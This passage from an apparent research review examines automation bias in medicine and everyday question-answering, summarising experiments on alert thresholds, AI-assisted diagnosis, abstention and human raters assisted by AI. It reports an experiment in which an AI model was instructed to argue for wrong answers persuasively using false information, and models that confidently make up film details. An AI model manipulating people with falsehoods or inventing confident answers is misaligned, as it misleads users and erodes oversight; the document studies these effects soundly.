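Both kinds of mistake were equally visible in this study, because a light appeared every time and students learned after each image whether they had been right. This counts against the explanation that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, and so stop trusting the absence of an alarm as soon as they doubt the system for any reason. The students also trusted the lights too little overall, since they would have done better by following them and ignoring the images.

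These results seem to contradict the prescribing experiment, where students relied far too much on the absence of an alert. The results probably differ because misses reduce reliance only when people learn about them. Dixon's students knew the alarm would miss failures, saw a green or red screen after every round, and experienced 32 misses in under an hour. A doctor whose system fails to flag a dangerous drug may not find out for weeks, if at all.

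### Choosing the threshold

Most detection software gives each case a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold the designer chose. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems and produces more false alarms. Suppose a hospital writes 1,000 prescriptions, of which 20 are dangerous, and compares two settings of the same system.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
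| Dangerous prescriptions flagged | 18 | 12 |
| Safe prescriptions flagged | 98 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 16% | 55% |
| Dangerous prescriptions not flagged | 2 | 8 |
| Share of silences that are right | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The low threshold would be safer if doctors acted on every correct alert, because it flags six more dangerous prescriptions than the high threshold. But five out of six of its alerts are false, and doctors may start dismissing them. If they act on only half of the correct alerts, the system stops nine dangerous prescriptions, compared with 12 at the high threshold if they act on every correct alert.

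The last row helps to explain why errors of omission are so hard to correct by experience. The high threshold misses four times as many dangerous prescriptions as the low one, yet at either setting the absence of an alert is correct more than 99% of the time. A doctor would notice the difference between 16% and 55% within a day, but could work with both settings for months without noticing which one missed more.

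Newer systems go further and remove low-scoring cases from the queue. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, simulated this on 114,229 past mammograms, which included 864 cancers. They scored each with Mirai, an open-source AI model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. With a threshold of 0.05, radiologists would have skipped 36% of the images, including 49 cancers. When they originally read those images, they had recalled 30 of the women with cancer and missed the other 19. With a threshold of 0.20, they would have skipped 75% of the images, including 223 cancers, 141 of which they had caught.

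Moving from the lower threshold to the higher therefore avoids about 44,000 readings but misses 111 more of the cancers that radiologists had caught, or roughly one for every 400 readings avoided. It also spares some 3,400 healthy women an unnecessary recall. Bernstein and colleagues point out that radiologists with fewer images to read, and a higher share of cancers among them, might find some cancers they now miss. If they found 30% of these, the lower threshold would cause no additional misses, and the higher one would cause 121. The 30% is only illustrative, and radiologists who know that the AI has kept an image in the queue might also recall more healthy women.

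When a system filters out some mammograms before human readers see them, those readers cannot overlook cancers in the filtered images. Whoever sets the system's threshold, rather than the reader of each image, decides when to rely on the absence of an alert. They make this decision once for everyone and can calculate the expected number of errors beforehand, which is an advantage.

### How hard it is to check

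Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and rated each task for verification complexity, meaning how much mental work it takes to establish whether the automation is right. They found that automation bias occurred even when people had only one task, usually diagnosis rather than monitoring, if verification complexity was high. Human factors researchers had long believed that it arose only when people had several things to do at once, as in a cockpit.

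Most of the medical studies gave people a single task and showed clear harm. An earlier review by Goddard and colleagues pooled such studies and found that incorrect decision support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if doctors were wrong 20% of the time without support, they would be wrong about 25% of the time with incorrect support. The 26% increase is less than half the 58% in the prescribing experiment.

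Verification complexity could reconcile the findings from the cockpit and the clinic, because several easy checks at once can burden a person as much as one hard check. But the evidence for this idea is limited. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had tested their results against a control condition, and the prescribing experiment, which deliberately varied complexity, did not support the idea. Students with eight drugs and nine other facts to cross-check spent a smaller share of their time in the drug reference than students with three of each, but were no more prone to errors of commission or omission. Both versions may have been too hard, since students missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs even in the simple lists with the system off.

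How hard it is to check an AI's output also depends on the checker's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, from 2025, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without an AI system that flagged suspected ones. On scans where the AI had flagged something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the rate fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each of these rates is based on only 30 ratings, and they cover only false flags. Experience may protect less when the AI fails to flag something, since among the pilots in the simulator it was associated with more errors of omission.

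Designers can also change when people see the prompts. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants missed 26% of cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of healthy images when prompts appeared automatically. Those who could choose whether to see the prompts missed 32% but raised false alarms on only 17%, largely because they seldom asked for them. In a further experiment, participants who had to search each image before the prompts appeared missed fewer cancers than those who saw prompts from the start, with no increase in false alarms.

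Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the drawbacks of prompts made no difference, while a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance. Telling readers to search first is probably less effective than using a screen that withholds the prompts until they have finished searching. Alberdi's readers were told to search first, but they had the prompts on a printout in front of them.

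## Diagnostic advice to doctors

Diagnostic advice gives a doctor an answer, such as a disease, a risk score or a grade for a scan, whereas a prompt on a mammogram only marks a place to look. A doctor who receives diagnostic advice can therefore finish the case just by agreeing with it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how often radiologists would accept a wrong answer. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. For each image, it suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading breast images and choosing the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the experiment.

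| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experimenters simulated the system and chose its errors. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. It isn't obvious which way this distorts the result. Frequent errors gave the radiologists more chances to become suspicious, but the radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

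The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the experimenters acknowledged they had not compared these readings with readings done without AI. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these readers would have graded 60% of the images correctly alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have graded only 40% correctly, correct suggestions raised it by about 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20.

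Some of this bias may have little to do with machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

### Doctors trained to question the AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The course included critical evaluation of the models' output. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of them, the experimenters had planted errors in three of the six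 recommendations.

Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores for the leading diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%, respectively. Under the trial's registration, listed on MedPath, a reasonable alternative earns half marks, so these scores are not simply shares of correct diagnoses.

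The average also understates the effect of a flawed recommendation on someone who read it. Only half of the recommendations were flawed, so if the whole loss came from those cases, it was about 28 points per flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, those who consulted it lost around 40 points per flawed case.

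However, the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so some of that loss comes from lacking correct advice rather than from being misled. The trial also had no untrained physicians for comparison, so although the course did not eliminate automation bias, it may have reduced it.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. It gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

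That is a useful gain, but the traffic light is itself AI output rather than evidence about the patient. A doctor who drops a recommendation because the light is red may still not have checked the case. The experimenters also inserted the errors deliberately, which may make them easy for other models to spot. Several models are more likely to share the mistakes that models make on their own, so the light could be green for a wrong recommendation.

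### Agreement and overturned judgments

Some experiments count an error whenever a doctor's answer matches the AI's wrong answer, even if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate how often that happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI assistant followed every conversation and suggested diagnoses, which it displayed in 140 consultations and hid in the other 120.

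| | Suggestions displayed | Suggestions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI when the AI was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI in the other consultations | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

Doctors adopted 57% of the wrong suggestions they were shown, but doctors who saw no suggestion made the same mistakes 40% of the time, so the 57% figure alone would overstate the effect of the suggestions. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −3 to 37, so the experiment was too small to rule out the possibility that the suggestions had no effect.

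The second row comes from the same published counts. Displaying the suggestions raised agreement with the AI by about 18 points when it was not wrong and about 17 when it was. As far as such small numbers can show, good and bad advice swayed the doctors about equally.

A doctor changing a correct judgment after seeing the AI's wrong answer is stronger evidence of automation bias than a doctor simply agreeing with a wrong answer. The doctor who was right at first evidently had enough knowledge and information to get the case right.

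In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common type of DNA sequencing. In the 560 readings with the AI, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. They corrected a wrong judgment in 29 of these readings and abandoned a correct one in 38, or about 7% of all readings with the AI.

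This 7% has a different denominator from the other figures in this section, so it is less reassuring than it looks beside them. The denominator includes every reading in which the AI was right, and every one the expert had already got wrong, when there was no correct judgment for bad advice to overturn. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for five of the 20 images, and experts working alone had judged those five correctly 70% of the time, there would have been 98 chances to overturn a correct judgment, and the experts would have done so in 39% of them.

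The experts saw the AI's answer two weeks after giving their own, so they had not just committed themselves to one. But their answers could also have changed by chance in that time. Estimates of this kind vary a lot, and someone who says 27% one week might say 23% two weeks later without any AI. Some of the 38 overturned judgments and some of the 29 corrections would probably have happened anyway, and a second round without the AI would have shown how many.

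The AI still made the experts more accurate on average. Their estimates were off by about 14 percentage points without the AI and 12 with it. In the 38 overturned cases, they were off by almost 24. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see the improvement but miss these cases.

Doctors who get advice from AI do not always abandon correct diagnoses. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compares 1,680 diagnoses that physicians made before and after getting help from a language model. The physicians corrected 435 wrong diagnoses and did not abandon any correct ones. This result is impressive, but it partly depends on which cases the model got wrong. If it failed mainly on diseases that the physicians had also failed to recognise, there were few correct diagnoses that its wrong advice could have overturned.

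### Experience

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did better than their less experienced colleagues but still graded only 45.5% of the images correctly. That figure is rough because the group had only five radiologists.

A simulation published in October 2026 found that experience gave much stronger protection against wrong AI estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases, written by ChatGPT and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, randomly assigned to be right or wrong. With a wrong estimate, early-stage residents chose the correct next step 45.3% of the time, down from 77.3%. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 89.3%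 and 90.7%. Early-stage residents' accuracy fell further when the case was a cancer and the AI gave a misleadingly low risk, to 48% from 92% with the right estimate.

The two experiments required different skills. Dratsch's radiologists had to interpret an image, which even an expert can be unsure about. The residents read a written description of findings that someone else had already interpreted, and the AI's wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the right ones. An advanced resident who reads a description typical of cancer next to a low risk figure can tell that the two don't match. The advanced residents did notice, as shown by their median confidence in the AI, which fell from 5 out of 5 with right estimates to 1 with wrong ones, while early-stage residents still gave the wrong estimates a 3.

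Dusunceli Atman and colleagues count a resident's answer as automation bias when it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. The study had no unaided group, so this count includes any residents who would have made the same mistake alone. Some probably would have, because even when the AI's suggestion was correct, early-stage residents put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group.

Less experienced doctors also have more to gain from AI advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. Biased model output removed much of that improvement. A hospital that withheld AI advice from junior doctors would protect them from bad suggestions but also deprive them of useful ones.

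### Time pressure

In half of the pathology readings, the experts had ten seconds per image. They overturned 19 correct judgments under time pressure and 19 without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* treats the larger error as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, the difference could easily be due to chance.

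There is better evidence that hurried experts gave the AI more weight. The usual measure, called the weight of advice, divides how far a person moved by how far the advice was from their first answer:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. On a related scale from 0 to 1, the pathologists' reliance on the AI averaged 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so confidence in an AI-aided answer is poor evidence that someone has checked it.

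Giving the AI's estimate about half the weight is not itself a bias, because averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a sensible way to reduce error. Relying on the AI a little more under a ten-second limit may also be sensible. It is worrying, however, that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimates when those were poor, although less strongly.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

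In all of these experiments, the evidence against the AI's advice was in the case itself. Doctors in practice also see what happens to their patients, and they could learn from this that a system is unreliable.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people recruited online who said they were practising doctors. Each saw 60 fictional patients with the same invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it.

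| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the label led the average doctor to leave about ten more of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, which meant about five fewer recoveries. A doctor who withholds a drug because of a false label makes an error of commission, even though she gives no treatment, because she is following a wrong output.

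The treatment rates alone are weak evidence of bias because they are averages that include early decisions, made before the doctors had reason to doubt the labels. The effectiveness judgments are stronger evidence because the doctors gave them after all 60 patients. But these judgments also depend partly on which patients the doctors chose to treat. A doctor who follows the label and rarely treats "less sensitive" patients sees few of them recover on the drug, and so sees less evidence that the label is wrong.

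Vinas and colleagues do not show that the AI caused all of these mistakes. The doctors rated a useless drug at 47 out of 100 even for patients whom the AI had marked as less sensitive. People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and only the gap of about 20 points between the labels can be due to the classification. The classification may have the same effect whether or not it comes from an AI, since the same team had found the same pattern among members of the public without attributing the classification to an AI. The disease and the drug were also unknown to the doctors, so they had little to go on except the label. Doctors in a clinic usually have more information.

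### Helpful advice and rejected advice

Doctors also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access therefore gained almost nothing from a tool that was more accurate than they were on these cases. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

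The family doctors in Spain did benefit, naming the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they could not, after adjustment. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant. The results by case difficulty deserve little weight, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how often unassisted doctors had solved them, with about three attempts per case. In the hardest quarter the gain appeared to be 44 points, while in the easiest quarter the doctors did eight points worse with the AI. But a case that three doctors happened to miss would count as hard, and the next doctors would probably do better on it with or without help.

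How an AI presents its answer affects how accurately doctors diagnose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 real cases from a medical journal's image quiz. One group worked alone, and three others each saw GPT-4's answer in a different form. Radiologists who saw its step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. Scores were 5.0 points higher with a diagnosis without reasoning and 2.5 points higher with a ranked list of five diagnoses, but either gain could be due to chance.

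Radiologists who saw a list of alternative diagnoses agreed with wrong advice most often, although such a list ought to make people think more broadly. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its explanation was sound. With a single diagnosis, or with step-by-step reasoning, the figure was between 25% and 31%. The difference is large, though the comparison isn't exact, because GPT-4 failed on different cases in each format and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone. A radiologist can look for mistakes in step-by-step reasoning by comparing it with the image, whereas a ranked list mostly indicates which answer to pick.

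### Diagnoses that the AI leaves out

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis also misses the right one. These experiments count this as an error of commission, because the doctor followed bad advice. To isolate errors of omission, an experiment needs advice that is correct but incomplete, such as an answer that names a patient's pneumonia but not the blood clot in the same lung.

Most of the designs above cannot detect errors of omission. The pathologists saw a single percentage, the residents saw a single risk score, and every patient in the drug experiments had a label. Even the residents who underestimated a cancer after seeing a low risk score were accepting the AI's output.

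In four of Spitzer's 20 cases, GPT-4's five suggestions did not include the correct diagnosis. If radiologists with the list found those four diagnoses less often than radiologists working alone, the missing entry would be a likely cause, though the five wrong entries could also have misled them. Researchers could separate these two causes by using patients with more than one disease and giving all the doctors the same list, but with one correct diagnosis removed for half of them. Mammography experiments already make a similar comparison using cancers the AI did not mark. AuntMinnie reports that in one experiment, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer.

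In live consultations, unlike written cases, a doctor can miss information by not asking for it. The assistant in Spain had only the conversation between doctor and patient to work from, so it could not take account of a symptom that never came up. It also suggested questions. A doctor who relied on those suggestions might leave out a question of her own, and then neither she nor the assistant would have the answer. Scoring the final diagnosis would not reveal where the omission began, so researchers would have to compare the questions doctors ask with and without the assistant.

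Records of real use are even less informative about omissions. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits. The other 15.8% show that clinicians sometimes looked beyond it. But the AI's list was compared only with the diagnosis the clinician chose after being able to see it, so a visit in which both missed the patient's actual disease could count as agreement.

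## Answers to hard questions when people could say "I don't know"

The doctors in these experiments had to give a diagnosis, a grade or a percentage. Outside an experiment, people can often say they don't know, and a doctor can order another test. A study without these options can show whether AI leads people to change right answers to wrong ones, but not whether it leads them to answer questions they would otherwise have left unanswered.

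*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people recruited online were asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know". Some also had access to an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, though they never saw its name. Models trained mostly on online text tend to make up details like these because little of that text describes them, and this model's answers were nearly always wrong.

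In Study 1a, participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about one request in ten, so for Study 1b the researchers saved three of its answers to each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked. In that study, participants without the AI declined 44% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 3%.

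Marcoccia and colleagues also report that the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, averaged across the unpaid groups in Studies 2, 3 and 4. Average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale, but only Study 2 measured it. A news article, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), lists all these changes together as if they came from one comparison. In Study 2, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%. People may have declined less often in that study because rating their confidence in an answer encouraged them to give one.

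The change in confidence is the most worrying of these results. In Study 2, unpaid participants without the AI were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Those with the AI were right 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76. Low ratings on declined questions explain little of this gap, because even if every declined question had been rated zero, the group without the AI would have averaged only about 36 on the questions they answered.

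### How abstentions became errors

Studies 3 and 4 show most clearly what replaced "I don't know". Marcoccia and colleagues report how often people declined to answer and how often they were right, and the remaining answers were wrong.

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 3, unpaid:** no AI | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| AI on request | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| **Study 3, paid:** no AI | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
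| AI on request | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |
| **Study 4, unpaid:** no AI | 34.5% | 27.1% | 38.4% |
| AI always displayed | 1.2% | 7.2% | 91.6% |
| **Study 4, paid:** no AI | 39.3% | 27.1% | 33.6% |
| AI always displayed | 7.1% | 14.3% | 78.6% |

Among unpaid participants in Study 3, wrong answers were 47 percentage points more common with the AI. About 30 of those points match the fall in abstentions, and 17 match the fall in right answers. Most of this increase would not have appeared if the study had required everyone to answer. If everyone who declined had been made to guess and had guessed wrong, 72% of answers would have been wrong without the AI and about 90% with it. The increase would then have been only 17 points, or somewhat more if some of the guesses were right.

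Whether these wrong answers are errors of commission depends on what evidence people had. Someone who remembers Agatha's braids in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* but writes "finger waves" because the AI suggested them commits one, because she goes against her own memory. If she has never seen the film, then like the traveller with the translation app, she has nothing in front of her that contradicts the AI, and her answer counts only if she could easily have searched for a picture from the film. The researchers did not record whether anyone searched.

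Marcoccia and colleagues infer from the drop in correct answers that some people abandoned answers they knew or could have reached. Some probably did, but the marking scheme makes it hard to tell how many. It accepted "a car" for Monica's vehicle, and green, brown or blue for a cartoon turtle, so people without the AI could score by guessing. A participant who would have written "a car" could lose the point by copying the AI's more specific "Fiat 500".

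Participants with the AI scored close to what they would have scored by only copying its answers. Two of the 18 saved answers clearly contained something the marking scheme accepted, so a person who copied every answer would have scored about 11% on average. Unpaid participants with the AI scored between 7% and 10.5% in Studies 2 to 4.

### Requested and displayed advice

Search engines and writing tools now often show unrequested AI answers. Study 4 imitated this by displaying the AI's advice beside every question, whereas participants in Study 3 had to request it. Among unpaid participants, making the advice available on request reduced abstentions by 30 points and right answers by 17 points. Showing it automatically reduced them by 33 and 20 points. The researchers ran the studies separately, so they did not randomly assign people to requested or automatic advice. But the groups without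 the AI performed about equally well in both studies, so the comparison is reasonable.

Having to ask for advice made so little difference because people almost always asked. Unpaid participants in Study 3 requested it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, or 88%. If the entire loss in right answers came from those questions, the share of right answers fell by about 20 points where people saw the advice, the same as in Study 4.

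A request button may matter more for tasks that people believe they can do themselves than for questions few people feel able to answer, such as naming a minor character's car. In the mammography experiments, participants who could choose whether to see the prompts seldom asked for them.

### Paying for accuracy

In Studies 2, 3 and 4, half of the participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that the AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this in any of the three studies. Payment had no clear effect on declining in Study 2. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment appeared with every question, payment raised declining by nine points without the AI and six points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

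Payment also made people consult the AI less. Requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2 and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Right answers among people with the AI rose by about six or seven points in all three studies, but people without it improved only in Study 2.

Even so, following the AI was costly under the payment rule. The average paid participant in Study 3 would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and 36 cents with it, while declining every question would have cost nothing.

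These people may still have responded to the incentive. Under this rule, it pays to answer whenever you think you are more likely to be right than wrong, and paid participants with the AI in Study 2 rated their confidence at 73.5. If they believed that, answering was the sensible choice. A larger payment would give people more reason to check the advice, but someone who already feels sure has little reason to decline to answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly reports that bonuses did not significantly reduce over-reliance among people rating answers with AI assistance.

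### An assistant that is always wrong

Marcoccia's participants saw at most six pieces of advice and did not learn after each one whether it was right. People who use an assistant for longer might notice that it keeps making mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026).

Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

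For the fifth conversation in each of the first two experiments, the researchers chose a question the participant had felt very unsure about. In Experiment 1, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth, 95% adopted the assistant's answer when the assistant had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% when it had been right half the time, and 61% when it had always been wrong. In Experiment 2, participants received no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference, with 90%, 88% and 89% adopting its answer.

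Experiment 1 had no "don't know" option, but participants started with an average confidence of only 21% on the fifth question. After the conversation, their confidence averaged 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The people answering film questions had also become much more confident without becoming more accurate.

Experiment 3 was a harder test. For each of the 420 students, the researchers chose as the fifth question the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the students had a conversation with the assistant, and the rest saw only a one-line hint that gave the supposedly correct answer without reasons.

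| The assistant's first four answers | Switched to the wrong answer after a conversation | Switched after a bare hint |
|---|---|---|
| All right, with feedback | 67% | 25% |
| All wrong, with feedback | 21% | 6% |
| All right, no feedback | 38% | 19% |
| All wrong, no feedback | 48% | 16% |

Overall, 42% switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint. When students got no feedback, an assistant that had been wrong in every previous conversation led almost half of them to give up a right answer they had been nearly certain of. This is stronger evidence of harm than the film experiments provide, because each student had already given the right answer. However, the rates are probably higher than in normal use, because ordinary assistants are not usually instructed to win an argument by any means.

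It isn't clear why the conversations were so much more persuasive than the hints. In the conversations, students got reasons and could also raise doubts and get a reply. The experiment had no group that read one written explanation, which would have helped to separate these influences. The instructions also described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner only as "an advisor", and the word "experimental" may have made some students trust the hint less.

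Conversation did help students tell good advice from bad. On the first four questions, when they had no feedback and the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. With bare hints, they adopted right answers 25% of the time and wrong ones 32%. Students in a conversation had an argument to check, as did the radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning.

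Experiment 4 suggests that people trust an AI adviser before they have evidence that it is accurate. The experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave all participants feedback. When GPT-5 was right half of the time, 74% of people adopted its answer the first time it disagreed with them, and 55% did so on the fifth question. Human advisers persuaded 50% at the first disagreement. Jones and colleagues did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers', so people may have responded to the fuller arguments as much as to the adviser being an AI.

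### How far the results carry over

Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their AI model would get wrong, so the fall in accuracy does not measure how AI affects people's answers in general. They also tested three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same questions. These models were often right, although all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong. People who copied these models' answers could have scored far higher than people working alone.

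Whether it is bad to stop saying "I don't know" therefore depends on how accurate the AI is and how serious a mistake is. Under the payment rule in these experiments, copying the AI earns more on average than declining to answer if the AI is right more than half of the time. If a wrong answer loses five times as much as a right one earns, the AI has to be right more than 83% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, since they had no feedback and no reason to suspect that someone had picked the questions to make the AI fail. A person who has never seen a film and has usually had good answers from chatbots may reasonably accept another. The confidence ratings are harder to defend, since one might expect a chatbot to be less reliable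 on obscure film details.

The researchers leave open whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right. They probably would, because without feedback, Jones's participants trusted good and bad assistants about equally.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the closest test of mixed advice. In its first experiment, 359 people solved seven short puzzles designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. Some could consult a chatbot that gave the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong one otherwise. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it gave the right answer and 31.5% when it gave the wrong one, or about 51% overall, so access to even this unreliable chatbot slightly improved accuracy on average.

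These puzzles contained everything needed to check the chatbot's answer, but people who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time and its right ones 92.7% of the time. Access to it raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. In a later experiment, the pattern persisted when people were paid for right answers and given feedback on each puzzle. Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer, so their results cannot show whether a chatbot that is right half of the time also leads people to answer when they would otherwise say "I don't know".

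In all three sets of experiments, the AI gave definite answers even when they were wrong. If it had answered "I don't know" when asked what Monica drives, people would have had no answer to copy, and more of them might have said they didn't know either.

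## Human raters who judge answers with AI assistance

AI companies pay people to judge their models' answers, and use those judgements to train and test later models. A rater who accepts a wrong answer may therefore help to train the same mistake into the next model. Because answers are getting longer and harder to judge, researchers have tried giving raters an AI assistant. This helps oversight only if the raters still catch mistakes that an AI judging alone would miss.

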